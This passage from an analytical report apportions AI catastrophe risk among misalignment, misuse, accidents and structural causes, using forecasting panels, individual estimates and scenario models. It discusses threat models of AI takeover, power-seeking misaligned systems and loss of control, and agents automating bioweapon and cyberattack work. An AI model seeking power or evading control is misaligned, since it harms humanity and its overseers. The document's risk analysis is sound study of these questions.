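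Multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises can also bias an estimate, in a direction that depends on how the chain is set up. A member of the concerned group, alias Teshi, observed that sceptics list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out, then multiply the probabilities and get a low chance of extinction. The concerned group tended to list the things that must all happen for humanity to survive, and so got a low chance of survival. Either list can leave out ways for its outcome to happen, so a misalignment estimate built this way should carry a wide margin of error.

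### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel also estimated, under two scenarios, the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
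|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The question covers all four sources, but the comparison is useful because the slow scenario resembles a world without general agents, at least until 2030. The median risk by 2100 is 80% lower in that scenario. A narrow-only regime would therefore cover 80% of the risk if the absence of general agents were the only difference between the two scenarios, and if that absence lasted.

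Neither condition holds, and the two errors have opposite effects. General agents could still arrive after 2030 in the slow world, so some of the remaining 2% may come from them, and a lasting ban would remove more risk. But all AI is weaker in the slow world, including the chatbots and protein-design models that a narrow-only regime would allow, so a ban on general agents alone would remove less risk. The forecasters also thought rapid progress was dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and a ban would affect that only indirectly.

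In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Some forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. They presumably counted many engineered pandemics and wars as AI risks, while those who gave lower shares treated such dangers as largely separate. The amount of misuse and structural risk in the panel's AI total therefore varies by forecaster.

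If progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more cases pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. This risk combines misuse by rulers with structural risk, and it is almost entirely missing from the forecasts of death tolls. It falls well short of an existential catastrophe, though, because countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before.

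### Pandemics that AI makes easier

The best figures for misuse alone come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain scores on tests of biological skill.

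Experts expected two safeguards to remove most of the increase: making the models harder to misuse, and having companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's estimate was about 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports forecasts for worlds in which AI lets 10% or 50% of non-experts complete a demanding laboratory task. In both cases, the two safeguards together brought the forecast risk back close to the baseline.

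A chatbot that takes no actions could give the advice, so none of this requires a general agent. The safeguards would work on systems that would stay legal under a narrow-only regime, and by these estimates they would remove more than 90% of the added risk.

### Comparing a misuse number with a misalignment number

The 1.5% for an epidemic and the concerned group's 12% for intentional extinction by AI aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that misalignment is eight times as dangerous. The first estimate covers a single year, while the second covers most of a century. Extinction would also kill about 80,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000. Biologists made the first estimate and people already worried about AI made the second, so some of the difference may come from who was answering.

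A rough comparison is possible with some strong assumptions. If the added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year lasted from 2028 to 2100, there would be an average of about 0.9 extra epidemics over those 73 years. About one in seven of these epidemics would have to kill everyone to contribute as much extinction risk as the concerned group's 12%, compared with about one in 6,000 to match the sceptics' 0.015% for intentional extinction by AI.

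One in seven is hard to believe, given how much worse than the threshold an epidemic would have to be, but one in 6,000 is not obviously too high. The pandemic forecast is therefore compatible with both groups' views of which source is larger, and which view is right depends mostly on how likely one thinks misalignment is. With both safeguards in place, there would be about 0.07 extra epidemics on average, so misuse of this kind could not reach 12% even if every one of them killed everyone.

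The comparison changes for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. In the tournament's separate survey, superforecasters put the chance that engineered pathogens kill that many people by 2100 at 0.8%. The baseline of 0.3% a year implies about 0.2 human-caused epidemics over the same 73 years, so roughly one in 27 would have to grow that large for the two estimates to agree. Applying that rate to the extra AI-enabled epidemics gives a risk of about 3%, or about 0.3% with safeguards. The 2026 panel gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind this large by 2100 if progress is rapid, so AI-enabled pandemics would make up about 3% of that risk with safeguards and 32% without them.

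That range combines three panels, each from a different year, and the 2022 forecasters may already have included some AI assistance in their estimates. It also leaves out every other form of misuse, such as coups and attacks on infrastructure. The calculation shows that misuse can be a substantial part of catastrophic risk while adding little to extinction risk, but it is too rough to determine either share.

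### Does a poor record on AI progress discredit the risk estimates?

The tournament's forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train. The experts were closer on the Olympiad, which is some reason to give their higher risk estimates more weight.

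Correcting the sceptics' timelines would close part of the gap in risk estimates, but it is unclear how much, because the two sides disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. When the tournament's organisers told superforecasters to assume human-level AI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, still a third of the figure AI experts gave without that assumption.

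Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried about AI than most, had other complaints. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and he thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. The 2023 study addresses some of this, since its sceptics read the main arguments and questioned specialists, yet barely changed their forecasts. But the recruiters chose these sceptics for their low forecasts, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

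More recent forecasters did better on AI's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most were junior, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for a very hard mathematics test (40%, against an actual score of 40.7%) but too low for professional hacking tasks (62% against 82%). They also expected the leading companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

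The same people had forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 65% chance that the rating for autonomy would go from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high. Both happened. Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed the second mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts, and notes that a separate study found that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

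This gives some reason to raise misuse estimates from before 2025, and to start from the pandemic study's 1.5% instead of its baseline when judging the risk without safeguards. It is not strong evidence that forecasters underestimate misuse more than misalignment, because an event correctly given a 30% chance still happens three times in ten, and the two ratings had different thresholds. A company's danger rating also describes what a model could help someone do, and testing the model doesn't measure the motives, policing and safeguards that determine whether anyone does it.

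*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a broader objection in its title. Rosenberg and colleagues concede much of it. They know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

A forecaster who underestimates every danger by a factor of ten still gets each source's share of the total risk right, but an error about misalignment alone distorts the shares badly. The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed most about misalignment.

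## What do individual and modelled estimates show when taken apart?

A few people have published a probability of AI catastrophe together with the parts that make it up. Each estimate's parts were chosen by a single person or team, so they add up to the total, while medians from surveys and forecasting panels often don't. The parts are still guesses, and whoever made the estimate has usually thought much harder about one part than about the rest.

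### Christiano's three kinds of ruined future

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who wrote "What failure looks like", gave one of the clearest breakdowns of an individual estimate in April 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete at 46%.

| Outcome | Percentage points | Share of the 46 | Points in which most people die |
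|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 | 48% | 11 |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9 | 20% | 9 |
| Some other permanent failure, such as a lasting dystopia or an unwise commitment | 15 | 33% | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 100% (rounded) | 20 |

Christiano described a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people. He assigned 15 of the 22 points for takeover to systems that people build and 7 to smarter systems that those systems build later. All 22 belong under misalignment. The 9 points for other mass deaths and the 15 for other failures each combine misuse with structural risk, and he gave no separate figure for accidents.

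Christiano's takeover share of 48% is close to the 50% that the median respondent in the 2020 survey gave to misaligned AI. It rises only to 55% if we count only futures in which most people die (11 points out of 20). The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study attributed at least three-quarters of extinction risk to misaligned AI. Christiano's share is lower partly because he thought only about half of takeovers would kill most people within ten years. He found it plausible that AI systems would care about humans a little, which might be enough to keep people alive.

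Christiano also treated every non-takeover disaster that kills most people as permanent, and later admitted this was imprecise. If survivors rebuilt after nine in ten of those disasters, the 9 points would shrink to about 1, and takeover would make up 58% of the total.

Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15 points for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to those. Takeover's share of the total depends heavily on the 24 points outside takeover, which he had thought about only in passing. Halving those points would raise the share to 65%, and doubling them would lower it to 31%.

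Another person who replied to Christiano's post gave almost the same probability of takeover, 24%, but a total risk of only 31%, which makes takeover 77% of the risk. The total was lower because this person thought the world was very robust, so civilisation was less likely to fail in other ways. But they also left 33% for futures that fit none of their categories. If half of that 33% turned out to be catastrophes without a takeover, the takeover share would fall to about 51%.

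A narrow-only regime would probably remove more of Christiano's 46% estimate than the part he assigned to AI takeover. The whole estimate covers the ten years after people build AI that makes human labour obsolete, and the regime would forbid such AI if it acted as an agent. Christiano expected this AI to speed up change so much that people might fight a far more destructive war or lock in a bad political system before they understood what they were doing. Without it, change would be slower, but some danger would remain because a major war can break out in any decade and narrow AI tools can speed up weapons research.

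Christiano's covered share is therefore between 48%, if none of the other 24 points requires general agents, and 100%, if all of them do. If half do, it is 74%. Christiano said he would not describe some of these later disasters as coming "from AI", but the covered share includes them if they require general agents.

### What Christiano said in 2026

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports this warning without a percentage, but Christiano gave several percentages elsewhere in the lectures and in an interview the following week.

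| Event | Period | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, if developers go as fast as possible | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| AI takeover | 1 year | nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | 1 year | "maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |

The 20% in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) is compatible with the 10% in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The 20% includes collateral damage from misaligned AI that never takes over, and the 10% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Christiano also told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen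 and not for OpenAI.

Christiano's estimate of roughly 50% in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) may reflect a change in his timing more than in how dangerous he thinks powerful AI is. In 2023, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, but he set no date. In 2026, he gave similar odds within three years on a reckless path, and about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. The conditions on the 2023 and 2026 takeover estimates differ, though, because developers could move as fast as possible and still make some effort at safety.

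Christiano's current shares are unknown because none of the new numbers comes with a total. If takeover now has a 50% chance, and the other failures are as likely as before in worlds that escape a takeover (24 chances in 78), those failures would add about 15 percentage points and takeover would make up roughly 76% of the total. But faster progress would probably make the other failures more likely too, which would lower takeover's share.

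Sorting Christiano's estimates by keyword could also put them in the wrong category. He told a lecture audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", and Gibbs (2026) used the phrase in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. This report counts the remark as misalignment, not as an accident, because the lecture was about AI systems that pursue their own goals and cannot be stopped.

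### A tree of catastrophes

The 2023 contest essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gets its loss-of-control figures from a scenario tree. The tree starts from the assumption that a catastrophe has happened, then branches on four questions: whether competition between companies or countries was intense, whether AI went quickly from human-level to vastly superhuman, whether one system dominated or there were several, and whether the AI was misaligned.

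Each of the four questions has two answers, so the tree ends in 16 kinds of world. The writers gave each answer a probability that depends on the earlier answers. For example, they put 60% on intense competition, 50% on fast progress given intense competition, 40% on several systems given both, and 80% on misalignment given all three. Multiplying these shows that this kind of world accounts for 9.6% of all catastrophes.

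For each kind of world, the writers then estimated the share of catastrophes that involve losing control of an AGI. Their estimates ranged from 1%, where competition is mild, progress is slow and a single AGI is aligned, to 70% in the dangerous world just described. They also estimated how often humanity would fail to recover. Averaged over the tree, 35% of catastrophes involve loss of control. About 63% of those are permanent, compared with 36% of the others, so loss of control accounts for 49% of existential catastrophes.

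The overall 26% chance of catastrophe has no effect on either share, because it multiplies every part equally. The shares depend on only three numbers: the fraction of catastrophes that involve loss of control (*f*), the fraction of those that are permanent (*a*), and the fraction of the other catastrophes that are permanent (*b*).

loss-of-control share = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

Changing one of the three at a time shows how much the 49% depends on the writers' choices.

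| Change | Loss-of-control share of existential risk |
|---|---|
| None (*f* = 35%, *a* = 63%, *b* = 36%) | 49% |
| *f* = 29%, the average if all 16 worlds count equally | 42% |
| *f* = 50% | 64% |
| *a* = 95% | 59% |
| *b* = 55%, the highest value in the essay | 38% |
| *b* = 20%, the lowest value in the essay | 63% |
| *b* = 5% | 87% |

The writers say their conclusion holds even if humanity almost never recovers from a catastrophe. It holds if *a* alone rises to 95%, since other catastrophes would still make up two-fifths of the existential risk. The conclusion is much less secure if pandemics and wars are easier to survive than the writers think. They never let *b* fall below 20%, partly because they doubt that a civilisation reduced to a twentieth of its population could rebuild without easily extracted fossil fuels. Scher and colleagues, who expect humanity to survive such disasters,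 would choose a far lower figure, and if *b* is 5%, nearly all the existential risk comes from loss of control.

The loss-of-control share also depends on which scenarios are included and how they are grouped. The writers count a "production web", in which companies run entirely by AI drift away from human needs, as loss of control, but they put the similar scenario of AI-driven competition eroding human values in the other group. They assign less than 5 of the 11.7 points to misaligned AI that seeks power, so on the strictest reading misalignment makes up at most 43% of the existential risk. They also agreed with a reader that they had left out cyberattacks by people using AI. Adding those would lower the loss-of-control share.

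The tree suggests that a ban would remove more than the loss-of-control share. Misaligned AGI exists in 64% of the catastrophes, but people lose control of it in at most 35%, so in at least 29% AGI is misaligned and people still control it. Some of those catastrophes would probably not happen without the AGI, which is consistent with the earlier argument that the loss-of-control share is usually a floor.

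The essay can't show how much more risk a ban would remove, because its calculation assumes that AI never causes a catastrophe in a world without AGI. It gets the 26% by dividing a 17% chance of AI catastrophe, taken from Metaculus forecasts, by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070. If there were a 5% chance of AI catastrophe even without AGI, removing AGI would lower the risk from 17% to 5%, a covered share of 71%. The original forecasters were not asked for the chance of AI catastrophe without AGI.

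### Estimates that cover one source

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks down the risk from a single source. Its argument has six premises, and the probability given to each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
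| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate he later raised to over 10%. He was unsure even of the original figure, and gave a range from 0.1% to 40%.

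*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches these premises to its own list of claims. Both lists describe systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. A narrow-only regime would forbid systems that do this across many fields while pursuing plans of their own, so nearly all of Carlsmith's 10% risk would disappear if everyone obeyed it.

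Carlsmith's 10% is for power-seeking AI alone, so it doesn't show what share of total AI risk comes from misalignment or what share a narrow-only regime would cover. The report says there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI" but estimates none of them, and it also leaves out misalignment that doesn't involve seeking power. If Carlsmith's total for all AI risk were 12%, power-seeking would account for 83% of it. If the total were 40%, power-seeking would account for 25%.

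Dividing one person's estimate by another's total does not give a reliable share. Carlsmith's 10% for power-seeking AI is 85% of the contest essay's 11.7% total, but the essay's own figure for power-seeking AI is less than half of that total. Carlsmith's figure is still useful for estimating the absolute reduction in risk, because it indicates that a ban would remove at least about ten percentage points.

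Newer estimates have the same limitation. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). The summary includes no figure for other AI catastrophes.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is more informative because he also estimated existential risk from all causes. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six overall. Total AI risk can't exceed one in six on these figures, so unaligned AI would make up at least 60% of it even if every other existential danger depended on AI, and all of it if none did.

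Most of the other AI risk is probably spread through the rest of Ord's list. He gave engineered pandemics, which would presumably include a pathogen designed with AI, one chance in 30. He put dystopias in a group of other human-made risks with one chance in 50. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. AI that helps terrorists design a virus fits that description, but sorting by primary cause would count the result as a pandemic.

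The 60% is uncertain because Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the unaligned AI figure were a third as large and the others stayed the same, the lower limit would fall from 60% to about 33%. The scope of "unaligned" is also unclear. Ord wrote mainly about an AI system seizing control, but he also mentioned a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse, without giving either a separate number.

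### Sorting by safeguard instead of by source

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort possible futures by which of four safeguards saves humanity. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If powerful AI does arrive, it might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that threatens them. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed.

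"Destroyed" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, over a period of a few thousand years. It excludes a world where AI rules but leaves people plenty of freedom in their personal lives, though that would count as an existential catastrophe in many other estimates.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the method with five imaginary people. The last column below shows the risk when each calculation is redone assuming no ban.

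| Imaginary person | Chance that a ban succeeds | Probability of destruction | Probability without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Believer in alignment | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Believer in a ban | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

The table shows a problem with most published totals, which may already include some chance of a ban. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is the average of two equally likely cases, a ban on powerful AI with zero risk and no ban with a 12.5% risk. Someone deciding whether to support a ban should start from the 12.5%. Doing so changes how many percentage points of risk the ban removes, and would also change the covered share if some AI risk remained after a ban. Christiano's 46% may also include some chance of a ban, since it allows for realistic efforts to prevent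 disaster, but he did not say how likely he thought a ban was.

The safeguard method does not show where the danger comes from. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately combine misuse by terrorists with misaligned AI, because both need extremely powerful AI in their model. If a weaker AI made a terrorist group only slightly more dangerous, they allow the resulting catastrophe to be attributed to something other than AI. A successful ban then removes all AI risk by definition, for optimists and pessimists alike. That suits their purpose of asking what could save humanity from extremely powerful AI, but it leaves out the harm that chatbots and narrow tools could still do.

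### Why most public figures cannot be sorted

The people whose estimates the press quotes most often include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) examine what such numbers could mean. Their model multiplies the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, and that it is either misaligned from the start or becomes misaligned later and resists correction. Transformative AI here means AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people.

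Very different assumptions can produce almost the same estimate. Growiec and Prettner combine the probabilities of four things: transformative AI, takeover, initial misalignment, and an aligned system later going wrong. Setting all four to 50% gives a 19% chance of doom, which they match to Bengio's 20%. Treating transformative AI as certain and setting the other three to 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%, which is within Amodei's range of 10–25%. They stress that they made up these inputs and that nobody should attribute them to Bengio or Amodei. As far as they know, no expert has ever given figures for the four parts.

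Even real answers to those four questions would not divide the risk by source. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and misuse. Their "takeover" includes both AI seizing power and people gradually handing it over to stay competitive, and the gradual handover may be structural risk. They also set AI risk to zero if transformative AI never arrives, so their model, like the contest essay and *AI Survival Stories*, excludes catastrophes caused by narrow AI.

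Quoting an estimate can also drop its breakdown. Growiec and Prettner list Christiano alongside Hinton at about 50%, using figures collected by the campaign group PauseAI. That is close to Christiano's 2023 total of 46%, but AI takeover, the only danger in Growiec and Prettner's model, accounted for less than half of that total. A reader who saw only the list would reasonably assume that Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not.

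People's comments about their estimates don't help much in separating them by cause. According to Field, Hinton said at the November lectures that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. This suggests that misalignment is a large part of his 50%, but he could also be including wars or dictatorships in the total. Bengio and Amodei described how bad the outcome would be, but not what would cause it.

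## How much misuse, accident and structural risk needs a general agent?

Surveys, forecasts and individual estimates give some idea of how people divide the risk among its sources, but almost none of how much risk from each source would remain if nobody built general agents. Nobody has measured that, so the dependence values have to be based on what AI systems have already done, what tests show they can do, and some reasoning about what people would do without general agents.

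Without general agents, people would still have chatbots and specialised tools. The low values below apply if people without an agent would usually cause the same disaster another way, perhaps more slowly, and the high values apply if they usually would not. All the values are judgements, and readers who weigh the evidence differently can substitute their own.

### Can narrow tools add up to a general agent?

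Misalignment has a dependence of 1 by definition. The value could still be wrong in practice if general agents existed despite a ban on building them.

A retailer could buy separate narrow systems to forecast demand, set prices, order stock, schedule drivers and answer complaints, then connect them so that each one's output triggers the next. Each system would pass an inspection, but with enough of them the network might run most of the company for weeks with little supervision, which comes close to the definition of a general agent. Some researchers expect advanced AI to develop this way and call the result "comprehensive AI services". Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes how an economy built on such services could collapse, but in his scenario the collapse starts with a hackers' virus, not with any aims of the network's own.

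To take over, a network of narrow systems would need breadth, and something in it would also have to plan ahead and treat people's attempts to switch it off as an obstacle. A program doesn't need plans like that to set prices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that errors can spread between agents that work together, but they found little evidence of this in systems in real use. Such agents also tend to run on general language models, so their failures are a poor guide to how networks of narrow systems would fail.

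A network of narrow tools seems more likely to cause an accident than a takeover, so the value stays at 1. If one misalignment catastrophe in twenty were expected to come from such networks, the value would be 0.95.

### Biological weapons

Specialised tools account for a good part of the danger in biology. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the research organisation RAND, summarises an assessment of 57 leading tools, including programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. Assessors from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 of the tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need a closer look. According to Bengio and colleagues, 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

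All of these tools would stay legal under a narrow-only regime. An attacker would still have the best ones, because tools built for one task still tend to beat larger and more general biological models at it. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which specialised models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models did.

A "Red" rating describes what a tool can do for someone who knows how to use it, and most would-be attackers don't. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, a user needs enough biology and programming to choose a tool, prepare its inputs, understand its outputs and combine it with others. General AI can supply much of that expertise. Whether a chatbot supplies enough of it, or the attacker needs an agent, determines the dependence value.

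There is a fair amount of evidence that chatbots help with misuse. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, a task that only requires answering questions. In another, general models without safeguards helped people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work substantially more than the internet alone did. Earlier studies had found little or no such effect, but their samples were small and the models are now out of date. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk of misuse. It describes these barriers falling through literature searches, advice on procedures and help with troubleshooting, which fits a chatbot combined with open-source tools.

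An agent can both explain biological tools and run them. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND research from June 2026 in which agents could already select these tools and carry out the first steps of using them. The forum also worries that agents could rebuild tools whose developers restrict access, and could ignore or disable a tool's built-in safeguards. Teran reports that coding agents now turn a researcher's general instructions into working biological software with little supervision.

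The forum concludes that AI systems and biological tools may together create greater risks than either does alone. This is good evidence that the dependence is above zero. But the forum's "frontier AI systems" include general models that only advise people, so the conclusion doesn't separate what an agent adds from what a chatbot adds. The forum also says that agents able to coordinate a whole project from start to finish are still in the near future.

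Laboratory work is the main obstacle that a chatbot's advice doesn't remove. Teran describes the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can physically do as a significant constraint. Automated laboratories that customers operate remotely can repeat particular procedures, but they can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. An agent that could direct all of this work would remove the obstacle, which is the best argument for a high dependence value.

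Narrow systems might remove the same obstacle, however. Teran expects systems within two to five years that design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle, and thinks they may eliminate the need for laboratory expertise. A system that does this for one class of molecules would be highly autonomous but not general. GPT-Rosalind is harder to classify because OpenAI built it for biology and drug discovery, but it can coordinate more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. If regulators treated such products as narrow, the regime would prevent much less of the biological risk.

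AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* points out that violent groups are usually short of skilled people, because few talented people share their aims. If these groups could buy skilled labour from a machine, that shortage would disappear. Advice from a chatbot eases it only partly, since somebody still has to do months of work. AI Impacts thinks machine labour would raise the risk in this way, but not massively.

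A reasonable range for the share of biological misuse risk that needs a general agent is 0.1 to 0.6. The low value fits the view that the most likely attackers already have some training and need only advice and good tools. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their newest models gave meaningful help to users with some technical background, but not expert-level help with new catastrophic weapons, which is compatible with that view. Someone who thinks most attacks fail because nobody in the group can manage a long technical project should prefer the high value.

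### Cyberattacks

In computer security, the documented danger increasingly comes from agents. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, while people made only the critical decisions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still knew of no real attack that a general-purpose AI had carried out from start to finish. AI systems tended to lose track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors.

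*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use programs, originally written to test defences, that let an AI agent carry out much of an attack. They combine these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent of these programs was reportedly used in an October breach of the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

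On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find.

Like coding agents, these hacking agents run on general models, so a narrow-only regime would forbid them.

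Attackers would have substitutes for general agents. The NCSC says the agents exploit no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Human hackers could carry out the same attacks, only more slowly and at greater cost. Narrow AI could help them. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. A program that only looks for flaws might well count as narrow, and a human team could then exploit the flaws it found.

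But speed and cost matter more for a catastrophe than for an ordinary breach. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and none of the autumn's attacks came near the thresholds used for catastrophic risk. To do damage on that scale, attackers would probably have to disable power, banking and hospitals in many places at once, and keep disabling them while engineers tried to restore service. Few human teams are large enough for that. According to the NCSC, agents can search exhaustively, learn from each failure and run in large numbers. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years.

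Defenders would also lose something under a narrow-only regime. Alexander Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. The head of the NCSC credits AI with helping people find and repair such flaws faster than ever. If agents eventually helped defenders more than attackers, the dependence value would be negative. But the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences.

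The range for cyberattacks is therefore 0.4 to 0.9, the highest for any kind of misuse except seizures of power.

### Weapons, persuasion and seizures of power

Samuel Martin's overview places biological and cyber weapons in the near term, followed by autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research. Advanced nuclear arms, nanotechnology and orbital weapons come last. Only part of this list needs general agents. A drone has to steer, avoid obstacles and recognise a target, and a narrow system can do all three. Coordinating a swarm of drones is also a bounded task.

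Faster weapons research is more likely to have a high value, because inventing a new weapon involves reading, design, simulation, purchasing and testing. Agents could do much of this for a country that lacks the scientists. A country that has the scientists could still work faster with narrow design tools and a chatbot. For weapons other than biological and cyber ones, a value of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable.

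Persuasion needs agents least. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments, and that influence campaigns already use AI to produce it. A chatbot can write the material, and a person or a simple script can post it. Agents could hold thousands of long conversations under false names without staff, so the value is above zero, but probably no higher than 0.4. Persuasion is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It matters mainly because it could help a would-be dictator or a government that wants a war.

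In seizures of power, by contrast, obedient general agents could replace the officials and officers whom a coup normally needs. Even a very capable chatbot can't replace them, because people still have to carry out each order and can refuse. The range for seizures of power is 0.5 to 0.9. The lower bound is not higher because narrow surveillance and military tools could also give a ruler a great deal of power.

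Combining these ranges into one value for misuse also requires assuming how the risk of an existential catastrophe divides among the five kinds of misuse. The shares in the last column are judgements too.

| Kind of misuse | Main source of the documented or expected danger | Low | High | Assumed share of misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialised tools and general models, increasingly with agents | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50% |
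| Cyberattacks | General agents | 0.4 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Other weapons | Mostly narrow systems | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Persuasion | General models that only produce text | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5% |
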